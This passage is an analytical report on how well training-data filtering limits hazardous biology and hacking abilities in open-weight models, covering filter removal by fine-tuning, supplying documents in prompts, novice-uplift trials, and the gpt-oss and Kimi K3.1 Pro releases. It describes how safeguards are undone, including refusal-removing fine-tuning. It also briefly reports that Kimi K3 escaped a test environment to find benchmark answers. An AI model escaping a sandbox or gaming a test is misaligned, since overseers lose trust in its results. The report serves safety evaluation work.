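These models caught up with the unfiltered model on average, unlike the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*, but they still performed somewhat worse on a few sets of mutation measurements.

The highest costs of undoing the filter are for a test group of bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, which few people would worry about. In the 650-million-parameter model, the officially listed pathogens took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, about a third as much compute. The headline figure of nearly $80 therefore probably overstates the cost of undoing the part of the filter that matters most.

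At 650 million parameters, retraining lowered the loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 and raised it on non-viral proteins by only 0.011 to 0.026, which someone who wanted the viral ability would hardly notice. The recovery also extended beyond test scores. After the researchers further trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements, the two models' rank correlations were within 0.005 of each other on both viral and non-viral proteins.

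### Does size make filters harder to undo?

The amount of training needed to recover from filtering rose steeply with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn faster, but filtering also left those models with a wider gap to close, which outweighed the faster learning.

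The researchers conclude that larger models need a larger share of the pretraining tokens for recovery, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for medical text. The researchers' figures clearly support this up to 650 million parameters. From 150 million to 650 million parameters, the compute needed rose at least ninefold while the parameter count rose only about fourfold, so the number of tokens must also have risen.

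The evidence for the last step is weaker. The largest model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Dividing its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, a range that includes the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6, so the largest model may have needed more tokens than the smaller one, about as many, or slightly fewer.

Undoing the filter costs very little to begin with. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, it would be roughly $1,600 to $2,600 for a model of 100 billion parameters. A small company or a well-funded individual could afford even ten times that.

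### Recovery from permitted data

Someone trying to improve a filtered model's predictions about viral mutations may not need viral data. Maiwald and colleagues retrained the largest tier-0 model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter was not meant to exclude. Its average correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without such retraining. The same method closed 33% of the gap on a separate group of 16 viral tests, whose proteins were unlike those in the retraining data.

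The unfiltered model also gained from this training and stayed ahead by 0.091. The filter still made a difference, but training on data that would not normally be restricted restored part of the lost ability. This was a harder test for a filter than the Wikipedia articles in *Deep Ignorance*, because measurements of protein mutations are directly relevant to predicting viral ones.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance between runs. They used a single model design, which predicts viral proteins poorly compared with other protein models. They also stopped training after 150,000 steps, instead of the 500,000 used for the original ESM-2. The damage from filtering was still growing at that point, so a fully trained model might lose more ability. But they tried only one way of restoring the lost ability, and one that needs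 fewer resources may exist.

All three tasks measure ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The researchers know of no benchmark that would convert a change in rank correlation into a level of danger for this kind of model. A drop of 0.124 might remove something important to a person designing a pathogen, or it might make no practical difference.

### Retraining Evo 2

Black and colleagues tested whether the filter on Evo 2 would survive fine-tuning. They retrained the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans, keeping back 12 others for testing. As a control, they retrained a second copy on bacteriophages. To save computing, they first cut the length of sequence that the model could handle at once from a million letters to 4,096. The median perplexities were:

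| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 genomes used in retraining | The 12 unseen genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Retrained on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Retrained on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Before retraining, the model did little better than random guessing, which would score 4. Retraining improved its performance greatly on the 110 genomes used for retraining but only slightly on the others, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new viruses. More than a third of the improvement on the other genomes also appeared in the control, perhaps because any retraining repaired some of the damage from shortening the sequences. The remaining difference between the two retrained copies was not statistically significant.

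A second test gave clearer evidence that some learning carried over. Black and colleagues tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 evade antibodies, although none of the models had trained on that virus. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen antibody-evading mutation above a randomly chosen mutation without that effect. The model retrained on human viruses scored 0.59, while the original model and the control did no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

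An existing tool built for this purpose scored 0.8 and would be a better choice for anyone who wanted such predictions, so the retrained Evo 2 adds little risk for this task. Black and colleagues reply that one general model might be useful for many other tasks that they did not test. They also did not examine whether retraining restored the ability to generate viral sequences, which is arguably the greater worry.

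Black and colleagues say that retraining can to some degree "rescue" abilities that the filter suppressed. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much the filter had suppressed. Retraining recovered nearly everything if an unfiltered model would have scored 0.6, but most of the filter's effect survived if it would have scored 0.8. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same objection, although Aaron Maiwald also co-wrote the earlier paper. The experiment shows that the filtered model can learn something about human viruses from a modest number of genomes, but it does not measure how durable the filter is.

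### Controlling the data instead

Retraining requires data and some skill, and the skill is becoming easier to obtain. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says that language models could add to the danger by helping people remove safeguards from open biological models, among other ways. It concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse these models but does not stop them when the removed data is public.

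*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to the most dangerous biological data before it reaches AI developers. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data and would carry no restrictions. Level 1 includes the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Levels 2 and 3 add data that links viruses to traits such as which species they infect or how easily they spread, with Level 2 covering animals and Level 3 covering humans. Level 4 covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses in which such traits are enhanced.

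Controls would become stricter with each level. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved scientists run their code on the data without downloading it. Staff check the results before releasing them, and scientists could not take out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous material. Health researchers already work with patient records this way, though not for training large AI models.

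The proposal could make open release safer, because a developer has less reason to worry about publishing filtered weights if the data needed to undo the filter is hard to get. This assumes, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, that a model needs data on a particular kind of virus to perform well on it. A model that could generalize from related viruses to the missing family would defeat the controls.

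The ESM-2 results support the proposal on this point. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model, its performance fell mostly on those families. The model learned little about them from the families left in the data, which the researchers call encouraging for data controls. This also means the controls could be narrow and leave most virology data untouched.

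Other results from the same study are less favourable. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities, so they put plain sequences on the lowest restricted level. But Maiwald and colleagues used sequences alone to restore the ability to predict mutation effects. Bloomfield and colleagues mention other models that predict viral fitness from sequences, and accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from such data. The partial recovery from non-viral measurements is also a problem, because those measurements would be on level 0.

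The proposal also comes too late to support the filters on Evo 2 and ESM3-open, because it covers newly created data and most of the sequences needed to retrain these models are already in public databases. It could do more for future laboratory measurements, but Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because scientists need to share data quickly to fight it. Nobody could withdraw the data downloaded during the outbreak after it ended.

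## Information supplied at the time of use

Someone who has the documents a filter removed can retrain a model on them, as researchers did with Evo 2 and the *Deep Ignorance* models. A language model can also use information in its prompt, so its user can often put the documents there instead of retraining.

### Reading without having learned

A language model writes using both its weights and the text in its context window, which holds the conversation so far and anything the user has pasted in. Training teaches it general skills for working with that text, such as finding the passage that answers a question. It learns these skills from text on every subject, so removing papers on one subject hardly affects them. A filtered model can summarise a virology paper, just as a model whose training data ended in June can summarise a news article from July.

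If the model has a search tool, the user may not have to find the paper. The model writes a query, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the context window. The model can then search again using terms from those results. None of this changes the weights, so the user avoids the cost of fine-tuning.

The context window limits how much text a user can supply, but it can hold many papers. The hazardous-biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining were about 6,200 tokens each, so a window of one million tokens would hold about 160 of them. That is less than 1% of the collection, but many questions can be answered with only a few papers.

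### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much filtering matters when the prompt contains the relevant text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous-biology papers into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, once with only the question in the prompt ("closed-book") and once with the abstract as well ("open-book").

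The filtered model did little better than guessing in the closed-book test, but almost as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap may remain because the best answers combine what a model remembers with what it reads.

The paper compares the open-book test to a search that always works perfectly, since the model received exactly the right abstract and nothing misleading. In a real search, a model has to choose its search terms and judge the results, which the test did not cover. A filtered model might be worse at this because it doesn't know the subject's vocabulary, or it might pick up the vocabulary from the first few pages it reads.

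With circuit breaking added, the filtered models did much worse and tended to fail the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. This is because circuit breaking responds to the subject, wherever the information came from. It is therefore a useful addition to filtering in a model that stays on its developer's servers. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

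A closed model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive biological information in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model could host such a database too, but restricting access would protect only information that people could not find elsewhere.

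### The argument that it mattered little

In a footnote to their 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model that can find hazardous information with a search tool probably offers limited "uplift" (extra help towards a harmful goal), because a person can use the same tool without the model.

The open-book test fits this argument well. Its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so such a person would hardly need a model to answer them.

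But the argument covers only a model's use as a source of facts. A person who has found the right paper may still be unable to use it, because scientists write for other specialists and leave out what those readers already know. A model could explain the paper, adapt it to the person's situation and work out why a first attempt failed. How much the model adds depends on which kind of help the person was missing.

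### Facts, mistakes and practical skill

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use leading language models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, all on a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

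| Task | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| A biology coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long virology task, key paper supplied | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate overall, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers report the increase as 4.16 times, but that figure compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than accuracy.

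The internet group's poor performance suggests that access to information is not all that matters. These participants could search for as long as the task allowed, but they still got about 19 in 20 answers wrong. On the virology troubleshooting questions, novices with models scored higher than experts who had the internet but no models (0.277 against 0.222), although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

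The long virology task is the one exception, and it supports the 2025 footnote. Everyone who attempted it received the key paper, and the models made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. The coding task drew on the same pool of participants, who had science backgrounds and could program, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain why models helped so much with coding but not with the long virology task. But the long task is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

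Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful kinds of help from the models, and only 12% named spotting errors. But in the written answers, access to models raised the share in which someone corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, and the share that listed sources by 16. The researchers conclude that correcting errors may explain the gains better than gathering information does. The estimate for error correction is very imprecise, with a range from 6 to 67 points, and it relies on another language model's assessment of the answers.

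This matters for filtering because error correction depends partly on general reasoning, which filters are meant to leave intact. It also depends on subject knowledge, and all the participants' models had learned whatever their developers allowed. The study can't separate the effects of reasoning from those of subject knowledge.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted, without instruction, five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

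Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Some results suggest that models helped modestly. People with models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance), and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

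The clearest benefit in the trial was in growing cells, which is a routine technique in biology. A filter aimed at hazardous material should not remove a model's knowledge of that technique.

These results surprised many people because models had done so well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation non-profit whose staff helped run the trial. One explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that text can only describe.

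In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some had recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the whole explanation. If it were, neither filtering nor search would matter much, because the missing skill was never in the weights or the documents. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Novices are poorly equipped to notice such errors, so more accurate models could help them considerably more than those in the trial did.

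Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the trial's low completion rate overstates the protection, because the trial modelled a more demanding route.

Filtering therefore most directly affects a model's knowledge of specialised facts, which are also the easiest thing to supply from outside the model when they are public. The effect of filtering on troubleshooting is unknown. Planning relies heavily on general ability, which a developer wants to keep, and manual skill comes from practice.

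### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, expressed some worry that the work had painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. O'Brien still considered filtering successful at preventing a model from learning the filtered information, but insufficient for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model or supply the information in the prompt. In hindsight, O'Brien thought the paper should have focused on defeating filtering instead of showing what it could do.

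O'Brien also withdrew the argument in the footnote, attributing it to too much focus on the chatbots of summer 2025. A chatbot mostly answers questions, so a person who can already look up the answers gains little from it. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment. O'Brien already knew how to code and still got "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automated experiments around the clock.

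The agents did work that a person with all the necessary documents may still lack the time or patience to do. The footnote does not cover this. However, the evidence is one person's experience with tasks done entirely on a computer. Unlike the novices in the laboratory trial, O'Brien is an expert who can tell when an agent has made a mistake.

Biology has some similar cases. GovAI reports that agents can now do some biological design work on their own, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether agents can recreate biological AI models from limited published information. Some developers publish only part of how such a model works, to limit misuse. An agent that could fill in the rest would do what few readers of the published paper could do themselves,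 which is the kind of help the footnote overlooked.

Developers have also begun to test models on laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exploratory test that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow its GPT-6.2 Astra model can carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. Because the workflow is simulated, the test leaves out the physical lab work, where many of the novices failed.

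The evidence supports O'Brien's change of mind as it applies to work on a computer. It is weaker for physical work, where the best trial used models from mid-2025 and found at most modest help. The footnote may still hold for a simple question whose answer is in a paper's abstract, but few people would need an AI model for that.

O'Brien now thinks a robust safeguard would have to prevent an open-weight model from reasoning about a hazardous subject in its context window as well as from learning about it. Circuit breaking is meant to do this, but people can easily remove it. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, much as Jerry Wei of Anthropic had predicted. O'Brien believes a lasting solution will need new science rather than more of what developers already do.

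### Working out what the filter removed

A capable model might also reconstruct hazardous knowledge without any documents. General biology and chemistry remain in its training data, and it could reason from them to a hazardous conclusion using the same abilities that make it useful to scientists. The people who first developed each dangerous technique also had no document describing it. A user could ask for the result without naming the hazardous subject.

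But those people could do experiments, and Thinking Machines hypothesizes that reasoning alone cannot replace the results. A model could suggest experiments, but the person carrying them out would need a laboratory and much of the skill that the novices lacked.

Direct evidence is scarce, and some of it comes from much older models. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and named cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without written-out reasoning or examples in the prompt. The researchers warned that a model might similarly piece together censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data.

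The experiment is a weak analogy for hazardous biology. Distances to a few known cities are enough to fix a location, whereas hints in general textbooks may leave many answers possible. The model also already knew about Paris, so it only had to work out which familiar city the label referred to. That is easier than discovering something that was never in its training data.

*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models were poor at combining facts they had learned in training to infer a new one, although the same reasoning was easy when the facts were in the prompt. Training the models on examples of such reasoning did not help significantly, but training them to retrieve the relevant facts explicitly helped on one task.

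This suggests that the models could reason well enough but had trouble recalling the relevant facts when needed. If so, the finding offers little reassurance about current models. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning puts the facts it recalls into its context window, and a search tool can add the ones it doesn't recall.

Reconstruction is also hard to recognise. A filtered model that answers a hazardous question may have worked out the answer or learned it from a document that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which learned its French from such documents. Either explanation could also account for gpt-oss-120b's high WMDP score.

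One way around this is to ask about findings that nobody has published. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test built from 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, they were absent from the training data, as they would be after perfect filtering. OpenAI uses the test to explore whether a model could help researchers choose what to study. Its 21 results are too few for a precise score, but a larger set on harmless subjects close to those a filter removes would show how much of the missing knowledge a model can infer.

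For now, the scarcity of evidence for reconstruction is only slight evidence against it. The *Deep Ignorance* models showed little sign of reconstruction, but they were too weak to be a fair test, and nobody has published the same comparison for a model that reasons well.

### The same weights with better tools

A claim about filtering covers only a model's weights, but the risk also depends on the tools and documents people use with the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that online search limits what any safeguard applied during training can guarantee.

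A developer could measure how much protection a filter gives in practice by testing the filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model, each with and without search and agent tools. Suppose the filtered model scores 30% alone and 70% with tools, while the unfiltered one scores 60% alone and 72% with tools. The filter would then have lowered the score by 30 percentage points for a user who is offline but by only 2 for a user with an internet connection. If the developer reported only the scores without tools, the report would be accurate about the weights but misleading about the risk.

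Even the scores with tools would go out of date, because people can connect a published model's unchanged weights to better search engines and agent software for years after release. The developer has to allow for those improvements before releasing the model. O'Brien thought their own footnote about search seemed out of date after little more than a year.

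## Filtering claims in two open releases

The filtered language models in published experiments are too weak for most people to want to use. OpenAI and the Beijing company Moonshot AI say they filtered training data for two far more capable open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. OpenAI filtered mainly for hazardous biology and Moonshot for hacking. Each company also published a comparison that gives some idea of what its measures achieved.

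### Half the biology data

OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o for gpt-oss. It also roughly halved several biology datasets in the pretraining data, according to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, do not name the datasets or explain how the company chose what to drop.

Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than filtering it, because about half of any hazardous documents stay in. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, a finding that appeared in one document had a 1 in 2 chance of being removed entirely. The chance was 1 in 32 for a finding that appeared in five documents, and about one in a million for one that appeared in 20. Common findings would remain in the training data but appear less often.

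Kyle O'Brien welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgement that it filters pretraining data but thought OpenAI had given too little detail to support strong conclusions. O'Brien expected that a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets.

### The comparison with o4-mini

To see whether the cut had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The two do about equally well on general tests of science and mathematics, but OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the halving had worked. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the scores, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

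This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because the models differ in more than their biology data. If gpt-oss would have scored five points above o4-mini with all the data, and halving the data lowered its score by five points, the two models would tie, just as they would if halving had no effect.

This possibility has some support. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini by significant margins on HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health. If gpt-oss is stronger in medicine, it might also have been stronger in biology had it been trained on the full data. In that case, filtering would have reduced its biology performance despite the tie.

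The comparison provides even less evidence about the filter itself. Wallace and colleagues identify only the halving as a difference between the two models' biology data. GPT-4o came out almost a year before o4-mini, so OpenAI may well have used the same filter on both, in which case the comparison tests only the effect of the halving.

Another result suggests that gpt-oss retained plenty of virology knowledge despite both measures. In a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, every model OpenAI tested, including gpt-oss, scored above the average human baseline of 40%. The models could browse the web during this test, which may have made up for some missing knowledge.

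Wallace and colleagues also find the tie with o4-mini somewhat reassuring, because if the model lost little when OpenAI halved the data, an adversary might gain little by training it on more biology. That is plausible for the halved datasets, since gpt-oss had already trained on similar documents, but it doesn't follow for documents that the filter removed entirely. The researchers did not try adding those back, and they acknowledge that doing so might improve the model more than their own fine-tuning did.

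### Malicious fine-tuning

When OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss, it relied mainly on tests of malicious fine-tuning rather than on data filtering. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then tested the result. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues point out that this covers only the model as released, which an attacker can change.

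The researchers assumed an adversary with expertise in machine learning, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its general ability intact. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The biology training used a web browser and several sets of questions, including the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of the fine-tuned model.

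The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
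|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Higher than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

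OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models and gave most of them no web browser, so these results probably overstate gpt-oss's lead. None of the models matched experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains from biology training to removing refusals and using a browser.

Hacking improved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any scenario without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. If this is typical, removing texts about hacking may do little to limit a model's hacking ability, because that ability depends more on general skill at long tasks, which developers are working hard to improve.

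### A release decision that did not depend on the filter

OpenAI concluded that even a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b would stay below "High" and that its release would not significantly advance open models in biology. Filtering may have helped keep the scores down, but neither conclusion depends on showing that it did, because OpenAI measured what the model could do and compared the results with those of o3 and the open models.

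OpenAI's conclusion about how gpt-oss compared with other open models depended partly on timing. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when SecureBio ran its tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI relied on their scores to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, which would have been less clear a few weeks earlier.

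METR, the AI evaluation non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's methods but did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI asked it to suggest further tests, or ways to draw out more dangerous capability, that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It made 17 recommendations, and none of the six most urgent concerned the filter. METR counts eight of the 17 as implemented, including five of those six.

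METR's remaining concern was how OpenAI decides that a model has reached "High". By METR's account, o3 had already beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the fourth, on errors in published procedures, seemed especially important to the classification. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them or its reasoning. Although readers can see that gpt-oss was no better than o3 on most tests, they can't judge how far o3 was from the threshold.

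In 2026 Thinking Machines made a similar case for its Inkling models without claiming to have filtered their data. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to stop refusing. The fine-tuning was less demanding than OpenAI's because it trained the models only to comply, not to get better at biology or hacking.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's claim is about hacking and covers later stages of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot reported that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed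 both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be true of the text, which was part of a broad collection, but somebody must have chosen to include the security tasks.

There is no public evidence that Moonshot filtered the pretraining data for K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) refers to the removal of cyber-related data from the "training corpus", which could include pretraining, but Maier's more detailed account mentions only mid-training and reinforcement learning. Because K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, Moonshot would have had to filter the pretraining data before it trained K3. The safest assumption is that the model learned about software flaws from ordinary web text in pretraining.

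Removing reinforcement-learning tasks also works differently from removing documents. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was meant to keep a model from learning certain facts. Moonshot's model may know how a kind of attack works but have had less practice carrying one out. Ordinary coding tasks develop many of the skills an attack requires, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program failed.

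### A drop from 90.5% to 81.0%

Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished test of whether a model can exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. It succeeds if it uses the flaw to run code of its choice within three attempts, with the software's protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same test.

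| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The share of the improvement over K3 that the data removal prevented is

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 = 0.17

or about a sixth. The other five-sixths is in the version that anyone can download.

This is a better comparison than the one with o4-mini because, as far as anyone outside Moonshot can tell, the two versions differ only in the removed data. But the test may be very small. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. If each score is the share of tasks solved, the only test sizes up to 200 that fit all four are multiples of 21. If there were 21 tasks, the version without the data solved two fewer than the other, which could easily be luck.

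Allowing three attempts also makes strong models look more alike. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the scores would imply success rates per attempt of about 54% without the removal, 43% with it and 13% for K3. By this measure, the removal prevented more than a quarter of the improvement over K3. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide. The three-attempt score may also be more relevant in practice. Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker can retry many times on a private copy of some software, though retrying on a live system risks detection.

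People often publish explanations of disclosed flaws, and it is also unclear whether the models could look these up during testing. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to their hacking challenges. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. To interpret Moonshot's scores, an outsider would need to know what precautions the company took.

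### Moonshot's case for release

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but it does not claim that K3.1 Pro is bad at hacking. According to Maier, the company says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and argues that cyber capability should spread gradually. It also argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

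The argument about defenders is reasonable, but it also counts against removing the data. Finding a flaw to fix takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit, so a model that is worse at attacking is probably also somewhat less useful for defence.

The comparison with closed models is less convincing. A closed model may be better at hacking and still give attackers less help, because its developer can monitor users and block attackers. Closed models also keep improving, so a developer that only has to stay behind them can release a more dangerous open model every few months.

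Moonshot could make a stronger argument by comparing K3.1 Pro with other open models. On Moonshot's own test, the released version scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the version trained with the security data scored above it. Removing the data may have kept the release from overtaking an open model that people could already use. But if the test has 21 tasks, each version's score differed from DeepSeek's by only one task.

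Maier mainly objects that outsiders can't check the comparison, because Moonshot used an internal test. Independent testers could at least check the released model's score against other tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government institutes ran on the predecessor, K3, including ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

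Repeating those tests on K3.1 Pro would show whether the large improvement over K3 also appears outside Moonshot's own test. It would not show what removing the data achieved, because testers would need to compare K3.1 Pro with a version trained with that data. No outside group appears to have published a hacking or fine-tuning test of K3.1 Pro in the month since the weights came out.

Most individuals could not fine-tune K3.1 Pro because it would take too much hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 35 chips that each have 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one. But a person who wants help with hacking has little reason to fine-tune a model that can already solve 81% of these tasks.

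### What a useful claim would report

A developer could make a filtering claim much more informative without publishing anything hazardous. The basic facts would fit in a paragraph:

- the subjects and training stages that the filter covered;
- whether the developer removed material or, as with OpenAI's biology datasets, only reduced it;
- how much it took out;
- the filter's recall and false-positive rate on real training data.

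A reader also needs to know how the filter changed the model. The best evidence is a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter, which for a pretraining filter means pretraining twice. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so an unfiltered version would have cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times less compute, so an unfiltered version would have cost a little under $1 million, no more than the budget OpenAI assumed for its adversary.

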